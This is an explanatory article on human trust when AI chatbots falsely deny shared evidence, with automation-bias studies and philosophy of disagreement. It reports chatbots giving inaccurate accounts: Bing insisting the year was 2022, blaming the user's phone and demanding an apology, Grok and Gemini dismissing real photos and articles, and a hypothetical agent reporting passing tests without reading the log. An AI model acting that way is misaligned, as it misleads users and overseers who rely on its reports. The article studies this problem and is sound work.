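# When a Confident AI Denies What People Can See: Effects on Human Judgment and Trust

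## What it means for an AI to contradict shared evidence

People ask AI chatbots to identify photographs, confirm news, read scans and report on work the software has done. Sometimes the chatbot flatly states that something is absent or never happened when the person can see, or has seen, otherwise. Such an answer is a false denial. It contradicts shared evidence, which is an image, log, document or event that both the person and the AI have, or should have, to go on. How people respond is a question for psychology more than for computer science. Psychologists studied closely related responses, in research on group pressure and witness memory, decades before people used AI chatbots.

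### A photograph and two wrong dates

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), an AFP article, reports that the answer spread widely and that Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, was accused of peddling disinformation. When users challenged Grok, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but when asked again the next day, it said the photograph was from Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI that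 is trained partly on AFP articles, made the same mistake when AFP tried it.

In the second case, in February 2023, days after Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot, a Reddit user asked it where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly said it was 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the conflict, Bing changed the date to 12 February 2022, which was consistent with its first answer. The user replied that a phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It then gave the user a choice of apologising, changing the subject or starting again "with a better attitude".

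The exchange survives only in the user's screenshots. Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, published long extracts and judged them genuine because they matched other reports about the chatbot and the user's posting history looked real. Fortune (2023) covered the same conversation. Microsoft's public notes from those weeks describe the chatbot's general problems. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged difficulty with questions that need very timely data and with sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft later announced a cap of five turns per session in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

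Nearly three years later, a much stronger model failed in much the same way. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, told the model that the year was 2025, and it rejected this. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reprints his account. When he supplied articles, images and Google Image Search results, the model called them all fake, accused him of making them with generative AI, and cited small details in the thumbnails as evidence. He then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

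Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation), so his case alone is little evidence about the released product. But other users saw something similar after the release. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that the model's reasoning text described her factual newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", even though the system prompt gave the correct date. A user who read only the model's edits to the newsletter would not have known that it had rejected the facts in them.

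These stories spread because they were strange, and they are a poor guide to how often such things happen. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact has a rougher but broader record. Its *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes one clear false denial, in which Grok repeatedly told a user that a real photograph of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was AI-generated. From February 2026, Full Fact also asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about the claims it was checking, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. In most of them, the chatbots accepted AI-generated pictures as real or assigned real footage to the wrong place or year. Only one clip on the list, of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, was real footage that a model dismissed as AI-generated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after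 Full Fact had published its correction.

Both companies that replied objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the consumer product, and had often sent links to posts when it could have sent the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims on a retest. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its list can't be used to calculate an error rate. The list does suggest that false denials are a minority of chatbots' errors about pictures.

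### Why models issue false denials

An AI may contradict shared evidence partly because its training data ends at a certain date. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff as January 2025, ten months before the model's release. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model may revert to its training data. The warning is about invented scenarios, such as a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional, but a true report of something that happened after the cutoff creates the same conflict. The model has no sure way to tell a true report from an invented scenario unless it looks outside its training data.

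Most chatbots can search the web, but they don't do so for every question. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed this to training data that ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published in *Columbia Journalism Review*, disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first query probably never triggered a search. Searching takes time and computing power, and automated routing decides when a question needs it. Perplexity, another AI search service, failed the same test and added that "sensational claims"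 about a capture probably came from misinformation, which a user who had just watched the news would have read as a correction.

A different failure occurs when the model misreads an image or file, or never receives it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about pictures in 20 categories, with the pictures removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in such evaluations, most did so in 90 to 100% of cases. When an upload fails, the model likewise answers as if the picture were there.

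When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a scan or skin photograph that did not exist, its diagnoses of various pathologies together outnumbered its normal results. A false alarm is therefore more likely than a false denial. But "normal" was also among the most frequent answers, and a patient whose photograph of a visible lesion failed to upload would get a false denial if the model gave that answer.

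Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested a training method on ten base models. Before training, the models answered questions about blank or wrong images as if the images were valid in 45 to 88% of cases. Afterward, they did so in 3 to 18%. Blank images no longer caused any errors. The remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that were not the ones in question, such as another person's scan. As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images.

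These errors can mislead people because the wording doesn't give them away. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real pictures and descriptions of absent ones. A better model doesn't necessarily hedge more, either. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* cites a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on which Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, up from a previous best of 39%. Yet when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

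Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not fix any of these causes. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that explaining an error to a chatbot does not change its training data. That fits Grok's behavior, since it answered Yemen again a day after acknowledging the error.

### Deference and reliance

Deference means replacing one's own judgment with the AI's. It is not always a mistake, since the AI may be right and the person wrong. It is harmful when it becomes over-reliance, which means following an AI's output when it is wrong and one would have done better alone. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. A person who ignored every chatbot would avoid being misled by false denials but would not meet this standard, because they would also reject correct answers.

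Experimenters often measure deference to an AI by letting people answer, showing them the AI's suggestion, and letting them answer again. When the first answer and the suggestion differ, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts switching to a correct suggestion as warranted trust, switching to an incorrect one as overtrust, and keeping a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion as undertrust. Among participants who had no earlier experience of AI and read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They deferred often, and the explanations barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad.

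Research on automated aids distinguishes two kinds of error that false denials can produce. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated cue even though other information contradicts it. The Bing user would have made this error by resetting the phone's calendar to 2022. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible nodule because the software marked the scan as clear. Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking or weighing other information. This bias has a weak and a strong form, depending on whether the person knows of the contrary evidence.

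### In view, remembered or unopened

The position of the person who receives a false denial depends heavily on where the evidence is at that moment.

The evidence may be in view. The Bing user, for example, had a phone showing the date and could check it throughout the argument. A person in this position can compare the AI's statement with the evidence, so deferring to the AI means discounting what they can see.

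In other cases, the person saw the evidence earlier and now has only a memory of it, like someone who watched reports of Maduro's capture over breakfast and asked ChatGPT about it at work. Memory fades, and new information can alter it, so a denial may change what the person remembers as well as how much they trust the memory.

In the remaining situation, the person could consult the evidence but has not. For example, a software agent reports that all tests passed, and the user has not opened the easily accessible log that shows a failure. The user has no observation of their own to abandon, so what matters is whether the AI's statement convinces them that they don't need to look.

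People faced with the same false denial can have different evidence against it. Al-Qattaa remembered taking the photograph in Gaza City. The X users who asked Grok could see the picture, but a picture of a starving child does not by itself show which country she is in. AFP's record of who took it and where settled the matter, and most of those users had probably not looked for it. Their acceptance of Grok's answer therefore should not be read as disbelief of their own eyes.

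### Saying it and believing it

The Bing user's screen offered a button with a prewritten admission of fault and an apology. The user could have pressed it to end the argument without changing their belief about the year. A person can also argue back and come away less sure than before. Researchers who record only a single final answer cannot tell outward agreement from a change in belief. Better evidence comes from private answers, confidence ratings taken before and after the exchange, or a memory test given once the AI is no longer present.

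### What kind of evidence exists

Most of the research concerns wrong advice in general, and only a small part concerns false denials. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants got no feedback on the right answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time. But the researchers had picked hard questions. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right when choosing between two options, about what guessing would give. People who are unsure of the physics of a canoe have far less evidence to check the assistant against than people looking at a calendar, so the 48% figure cannot be assumed to apply to false denials.

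Evidence on false denials therefore has to come from several neighbouring fields. In studies of cockpits and control rooms, an automated aid conflicts with instruments that the operator can check. Studies of clinicians present a wrong AI reading alongside the image itself. Conformity experiments come closest to a flat denial of something in plain sight, although the denial usually comes from other people. Research on eyewitnesses covers evidence that now exists only in memory. Chatbot experiments include a conversation but usually lack decisive evidence. Hardly any study combines genuine evidence with a fluent AI that argues against each piece of it, as Karpathy experienced.

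## How far a denial should change a belief

It can be reasonable to believe an AI that turns out to be wrong. People misread logs and misremember events, and when a usually accurate source contradicts them, that is some evidence that they have made a mistake. To judge whether someone was wrong to defer, we need to know how much the AI's statement should have changed their belief. Probability theory gives the answer if we know how often the person and the AI each make errors. Philosophers have studied the related problem of how much weight people should give their own evidence when someone equally reliable contradicts it.

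### A failed test in numbers

A programmer asks an AI agent to run software tests, then opens the log and reads "3 tests failed". The agent reports that all tests passed. Suppose the programmer had no idea of the result beforehand, so the odds of a failure were 1 to 1. Suppose the programmer misreads such lines 2% of the time and the agent is wrong in 5% of such statements.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence. Here, the ratio is how often that evidence appears when tests have failed, divided by how often it appears when they have passed. The programmer reads "failed" 98% of the time after a failure and 2% of the time after a pass, a ratio of 49. The agent reports a pass 5% of the time after a failure and 95% of the time after a pass, a ratio of 1/19. If failure and success were equally likely at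 the start, the odds of a failure are now 49 to 19, a probability of about 72%. The programmer should still believe the log, but with less than the 98% confidence it would justify alone.

If the agent errs on only 1% of such statements, its ratio is 1/99. The odds of a failure fall to 49/99, a probability of about 33%, and deferring looks rational even with the log open on the screen. When the starting odds are even, belief should follow whichever party errs less often, but other starting odds can change the result. If only one run in ten fails, the less accurate agent should also be believed, because the odds of a failure are then 49/171, a probability of about 22%.

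A second, independent look at the log multiplies the odds by another 49, which raises the probability from 33% to about 96%. People can therefore often settle the matter in seconds, without deciding whom to trust, but only if they can still see the evidence and aren't relying on memory.

A 2% misreading rate is also high for a short line of plain text. If the programmer misreads one such line in a thousand, a failure is still about 91% likely after a single look, even if the more accurate agent denies it. Deferring to the agent makes more sense for evidence that people often misread, such as a faint shadow on a scan.

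The decision to release the software depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability of failure. At a 33% chance of failure, releasing it without another look makes sense only if an undetected failure would do less than about twice as much harm as a needless delay.

### What the sum assumes

The calculation treats the errors as independent. If the programmer would also make half of the agent's errors in the 1% case, those shared errors would never produce a disagreement. When the two do disagree, the programmer is then more likely to be the one who is wrong, and the probability of a failure drops from 33% to 25%.

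The second look also needs to be independent of the first. A programmer who opened yesterday's log by mistake will read the same wrong line twice. If half of all misreadings have a lasting cause like this, the second look raises the probability of a failure only to about 49%, and running the tests again would be more useful than rereading the log. Repeated denials by the agent call for the same caution, because whatever caused the first will probably cause the next.

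The assumption that the agent read the log is more doubtful. An agent that reports a pass without reading anything provides no evidence, so the programmer should remain 98% sure that the test failed. Even a modest chance of this greatly weakens the report as evidence. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of the logs it reads, but one time in ten it reads nothing and reports a pass by default. The probability of a failure is then about 84%, rather than the 33% it would be if the agent always read the log. As with descriptions of missing images, the programmer can tell little from the report's wording about whether the agent read the log.

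The error rate must also fit the case in dispute. If one run in a hundred fails and an agent reports a pass every time, it is wrong in only 1% of its statements, yet it misses every failure. A model may likewise answer most questions about dates correctly and still fail on nearly all those about events after its training data ends. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives a general rule. As Wilson quotes it, the probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned beforehand, conditional on "whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement". For a false denial, those circumstances include the subject, the date and any sign that a file failed to load, all of which a benchmark average leaves out.

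### Disagreement about plain perception

Philosophers usually discuss disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. Richard Feldman imagined two such people at a window overlooking a university quad. They have comparable eyesight and know each other to be honest. One seems to see the dean in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Feldman concluded that both should suspend judgment once they compare notes, because each knows that something has gone wrong but has no reason to think the other is at fault. The odds calculation gives the same result, since equal error rates cancel out and leave the odds where they began.

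This is the closest philosophical example to a false denial, but the conclusion drawn from it depends on the two people being equals. Matheson's *Disagreement* defends the equal weight view, on which peers should give each other's conclusions as much weight as their own. The view applies only when both have equally good evidence, reasoning and perception, and neither has reason to think the other is impaired on this occasion. Matheson accepts that real disagreements hardly ever meet these conditions. The more reason people have to think they are better placed to judge, the less they need to change their view. A chatbot may be better placed than its user to identify a rare skin disease but much worse placed to tell whether the photograph arrived, so disagreements within one conversation can call for different responses.

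Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two cases about splitting a restaurant bill. In the first, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely, just as someone whose watch reads 4:10 should trust it less after seeing an equally reliable watch that reads 4:20. In the second case, one friend gets $43 but the other says the share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend may then keep almost all of their confidence in $43.

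High confidence alone does not justify dismissing a disagreement, according to Christensen. In another of his examples, a lottery has a million tickets, and each ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. Someone adds up a friend's figures, finds no match with the winning number and is almost certain that the ticket lost. The friend adds them again and announces a win. The first person's confidence should fall far below a million to one, because either of them could have made the mistake. The diner can hold firm because comparing the share with the total is a very reliable check, and nothing suggests that the friend made it. Christensen's principle is that people should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning that is in dispute. The diner can therefore say "you don't seem to have compared your answer with the total", but not "I got $43, so you must be wrong".

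The user's argument with Bing about the *Avatar* film passes this test. Bing gave dates that contradicted each other, and the user could see this without relying on the phone, which Bing later disputed as evidence.

The lottery example also shows why specific claims deserve weight. An addition error would rarely produce the winning number by chance, so the friend's announcement is strong evidence. When an AI falsely denies what a person saw, the person's claim is usually the more specific one. Few people would misread a log and come away with three named failures, but an agent might write "all tests passed" without reading anything.

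Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. In Kelly (2011), *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and a peer gives it 0.2. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.5, whatever the evidence shows. But if the evidence supports 0.2, only the peer read it correctly, and Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far. On his total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the disagreement.

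Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should take other people's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who has found a sound proof that every colleague rejects. The mathematician should become less confident, because nobody can be certain they have reasoned well. But a sound proof is strong evidence, and one colleague's mistake should not cancel it. Kelly explains the $450 bill in the same way. The total on the bill is such good evidence that the friend's opinion hardly matters.

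He also stresses independence, since a few people who reach a belief separately may provide better evidence for it than millions who picked it up from one another. Le Chat repeated Grok's answer about the photograph from Gaza. Before counting this as confirmation, a user would have needed to know whether the two systems had drawn on the same material.

Other philosophers have looked for something in a person's own position that could justify favoring one side of a disagreement. Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, points to personal information. People know more about their own state than about anyone else's, such as whether they are tired or were paying attention. When their belief is already highly justified, this information can entitle them to keep it. Besong objects that the most straightforward reading of this view permits dogmatism.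 Bogardus (2009) instead explains the extreme cases by distinguishing between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. Feldman (2009) came to doubt that there is any true general rule about disagreement beyond following the evidence.

This dispute makes little practical difference for the plainest false denials. Christensen and Kelly both let the diner dismiss $450, and someone looking at a calendar is in much the same position. They also agree about close calls. Kelly describes two spectators who see different horses win a very tight race, and he accepts that both should suspend judgment because all they have to go on is how the finish looked to each of them. Kelly and Christensen disagree when the evidence is good but takes skill to read, as with many medical images. Kelly would let a correct reading count for more than a peer's mistaken one, while Christensen would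 ask for a reason, independent of the reading itself, to think the other party erred.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

All of these views let people weigh their own evidence against someone else's opinion. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's word should instead replace one's own reasons for or against the belief. The argument for this is that if people overrule a more reliable source whenever their own reasons seem good enough, most of their corrections will make their beliefs less accurate.

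In the test example, this argument holds for verdicts but doesn't cover confidence. If the agent errs on 1% of its statements and the programmer misreads 2% of such lines, always following the agent gives fewer wrong verdicts than always following the log. Weighing the two gives the same verdicts, because it also favors the agent whenever they conflict, but it leads to a different level of confidence. A programmer who replaces the log with the agent's word puts the chance of a failure at 1%, ignoring the best available sign that this may be one of the agent's rare errors. One who weighs both puts it at 33% and has good reason to look again.

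A defender of replacement can answer that people may stop treating a source as an authority when it contradicts itself or when other authorities disagree with it. That would allow the Bing user to stop deferring to Bing, but it doesn't help a person whose only reason for doubt is what they can see.

Even complete deference to an advisor doesn't always require accepting its denials. In Elga's account, someone who treats an advisor as a guru should believe roughly what the advisor would believe if it also had that person's extra evidence. Gemini 3 Pro stopped disputing Andrej Karpathy's claim that it was 2025 once its search tool was on. A user who treated the model as a guru should therefore have kept believing that it was 2025 throughout the argument.

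Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be authorities. The usual concept assumes a speaker with beliefs and an intention to communicate them, and AI systems may lack these. Rico Hauswald has argued that artificial epistemic authorities are possible. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that large language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held to account. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not oblige people to rely on a system, and that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise.

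These objections count against letting an AI's word replace one's own reasons, but they don't show that its word should count for nothing. Kelly compares other people's judgments to litmus paper, which provides evidence of acid because it reliably turns red in acid. An AI's statement can likewise be evidence even if nobody can hold the AI to account. Its weight then depends on how often the AI is wrong in statements of that kind.

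### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways people follow a wrong cue from an automated system when better evidence is within reach. In weak automation bias, they don't consult the accessible evidence against the system. In strong automation bias, they have attended to that evidence and follow the system anyway. Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the operator's training could recognize the contradiction with reasonable effort. If an impossible workload keeps operators from checking, the operators are not at fault.

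The paper draws on two explanations from psychology. In the cognitive-heuristic account, people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information, which fits weak bias. In the overtrust account, people think the system is more capable than it is. This can also explain strong bias, because someone who has seen the contrary evidence may still trust the system more than the evidence.

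Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when people could easily reach the contradictory information. When the information was harder to find, attention and effort mattered much more. Making a log easier to open should therefore help people who have not read it, but do little for those who have read it and still believe the agent.

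Strong bias is harder to demonstrate than weak bias because a record of clicks can show that someone opened a log, but not whether they took in its contents. As evidence of strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their independent assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

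Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on how reliable the system is, regardless of how confident the user is. This is their reply to a possible objection that the experts were unsure and deferred sensibly to a system they had reason to trust. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant likely to be creditworthy, without much confidence, and then sees an AI system label the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, but defers because the system has usually been accurate. They argue that deferring in this case is a bias, however unsure the officer felt.

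The loan officer example is convincing because the officer has a reason to distrust the system in this case, and under Elga's rule people should consider that kind of circumstance. The tumor figures are weaker evidence. A split of 38 harmful switches to 29 helpful ones could easily arise by chance if switching helped as often as it harmed. Counting only the harmful switches as bias also means judging each decision by its outcome, even though the same willingness to defer produced the 29 improvements.

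The paper also cites a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence that people will act against their own stated assessment, though a partner's past choices leave far more room for doubt than a line in a log.

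### When deferring is the better bet

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the two types of bias involve different moral failures. Weak bias is negligence when the stakes are high, because the operator should have looked. The odds support looking even when the system is accurate. If a programmer starts with even odds of a failure and the agent errs 1% of the time, the agent's denial still leaves a 1% chance of a failure before the programmer opens the log. If a failure would take a thousand minutes to repair, the expected loss is ten minutes, and reading the log takes one.

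Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong bias partly because it undermines autonomy. In their example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with spiculated (spiky) edges in a patient with a long history of smoking and judges that it is probably not benign. A decision-support system classifies the nodule as benign, and the radiologist discharges the patient because the system seems more authoritative. On many philosophical accounts, this action is not fully autonomous because it conflicts with the radiologist's own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't cover operators who are unsure and trust the system more than themselves. For these operators, the warning sign is trust that stays the same as the system's errors accumulate, since autonomy includes the ability to revise one's beliefs.

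The paper also argues that institutions can, over time, lead operators to stop seeing themselves as people entitled to decide. An employer may require a written justification for every departure from the system's recommendation, and operators may lose skills they no longer practice. The paper distinguishes this from outright pressure. For example, a doctor who fears that a monitoring system will flag them as an overprescriber may comply without trusting the system at all.

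Their other main objection is about the operator's duty. Institutions keep a person involved in life-and-death decisions so that someone weighs the reasons that apply to the case and can answer for the result. An operator who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has relied on the system's reputation instead of those reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a harmful error made this way more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

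Now suppose that in past disagreements over nodules like this one, the system was right two times in three. The radiologist first read the nodule as suspicious but, after counting the system's output as evidence, believes it is probably benign. Following the system no longer conflicts with that belief. It also doesn't show that the radiologist is unable to revise beliefs, as long as the radiologist would trust the system less if its record got worse.

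The appeal to duty is also somewhat weaker, because the radiologist can now give a reason specific to this kind of nodule and not just cite the system's general reputation. Discharging the patient would still be wrong, because a one-in-three chance of a dangerous nodule calls for follow-up, whether the radiologist reached that figure by deferring to an AI or without using one.

A real conflict arises only when no further check is possible. A clinician might have to choose at once between two treatments, where either mistake would do equal harm and the system is again right in two of every three disagreements. Overruling it in such cases would harm two patients for every one it helped. A duty of independent judgment that required this would put the clinician's role ahead of the patients' interests. Jovchevski and colleagues do not require this. They accept that deference can be rational when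 a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. They also let operators follow a system after critical reflection, which their proposed design tools, reflection machines and defeaters, are meant to encourage.

Overseers have another reason to report their own reading, even when they expect the AI to be right. If an agent errs 1% of the time and an overseer errs 2% of the time, independently, they disagree in about 3% of cases, and those cases include 98% of the agent's errors. If the overseer silently defers to the agent, none of those errors are corrected and the final error rate stays at 1 in 100. If the overseer reports each disagreement and an accurate further check settles it, the only errors left are those that both make, about 1 in 5,000.

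## Experiments in cockpits and control rooms

A person overseeing an automated system has to notice a disagreement with it before they can report one. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simulated cockpits and control rooms to test whether people notice. A computer announces faults or recommends actions, and the operator can check the same facts on gauges. The experimenters choose when the computer will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow it even when the gauges contradict it. These computers display short alerts and commands but can't argue as Bing and Gemini did with their users, so the experiments don't measure any persuasive effect of conversation.

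### Following an aid against the gauges

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports one of the earliest experiments, which compared electronic and traditional checklists in a simulated engine emergency. The automated system indicated that one of the two engines was severely damaged, while the traditional instruments indicated that it was the other. A pilot who believed the system would shut down the better engine and fly on with the worse one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75% of participants with the electronic checklist followed the system's wrong advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The gap suggests that the automation did a lot of harm, but the instruments can't have made the answer obvious, since a quarter of the traditional group also chose the wrong engine.

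A later experiment removed most of that ambiguity. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka describes 80 students who each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, and they pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students who believed this had no reason to trust the aid over a gauge, however good the aid's record, unless they doubted that they had read the gauge correctly.

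The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Of these students, 46% followed five or six, and only one followed none.

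Both kinds of event show people failing to use accurate instruments in front of them, but neither is quite a false denial. When the aid missed an event, it stayed silent instead of reporting that all was well. Some of the wrong directives announced a problem that the gauge did not show, which is the opposite of a denial.

By the report's totals, the aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses and students without it gave 71.9. On the other 12 events, the figures were 5.6 and 11.8. The aid therefore added about 11 correct responses and took away about six. If students had relied just as much on an aid that failed on about a fifth of events, it would not have improved their scores. This estimate assumes that all errors matter equally, which would rarely be true in a real cockpit.

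The students deferred to the aid even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. They estimated that it gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Commission errors were more common among students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66) and less common among those who thought it had given many wrong directives (−0.44). But the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so those who reported many wrong directives may have thought less of the aid because they had caught its mistakes.

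The students were all beginners with ten minutes of full practice, and steering took most of their attention. But experience does not seem to remove the problem. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false alert, although they said afterward that the alert alone would not have been enough to make them do so. In another simulation, of aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the controls contradicted it.

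### Failing to look and failing to see

The flight results don't show whether this was weak or strong automation bias. To find out, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that stated what the computer showed, what the gauges showed and how often each was right, so nobody could overlook the gauges.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, and the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices as the stated reliability of each source and the distance to an airport changed. On average, they preferred neither source, though some leaned toward the computer throughout and others toward the gauges. Most chose whichever had the higher stated reliability. Two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced no overall preference for the computer.

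For half of the students, the car and nuclear scenarios closely resembled a false denial. In the nuclear version, the gauges showed that the reactor core was overheating, but the computer raised no alarm. When the operator asked it to check again, it displayed a message that all systems were fine. Judging from Skitka's averages, students sided with the gauges in about 69% of these choices. When the computer reported overheating and the gauges looked normal, students sided with the computer in about 68%. They tended to act on whichever source reported a fault.

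Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may have been sensible. A needless shutdown would cut off electricity for hours, while a missed fault could release radioactivity, and the preference for shutting down was strongest when the scenario included that danger. In the car scenario, the preference for pulling over disappeared when stopping meant being in an unsafe part of town. People may therefore find it easier to reject a computer's denial when acting on the visible warning would do little harm. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the scenarios did not specify which source was right.

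Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulator followed wrong directives mainly because they did not look for other information. The evidence was indirect, because a student reading a scenario has no joystick to manage and can easily identify the better source from a written reliability figure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, instead recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis.

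Their first experiment simulated a space capsule's life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The 56 participants were engineering students who had trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen had to diagnose every fault themselves. The other 42 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, and some versions also recommended or carried out the next steps.

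Students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The computer recorded these clicks, which showed which readings a student had opened. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to check. The experimenters warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering repairs.

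The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly in how many students they misled.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. While the aid was right, the students who would later catch the error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, only those who caught the error slowed down.

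Noticing the conflict probably caused some students to slow down, so their slower pace does not explain why they noticed it and others didn't. But the others kept a steady pace, which suggests that they never registered a conflict. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something without noticing it.

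Click records can't distinguish looking without seeing from strong automation bias, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 other engineering students. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. Each student then reported which readings they had opened and what the critical ones had shown.

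Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway, but could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

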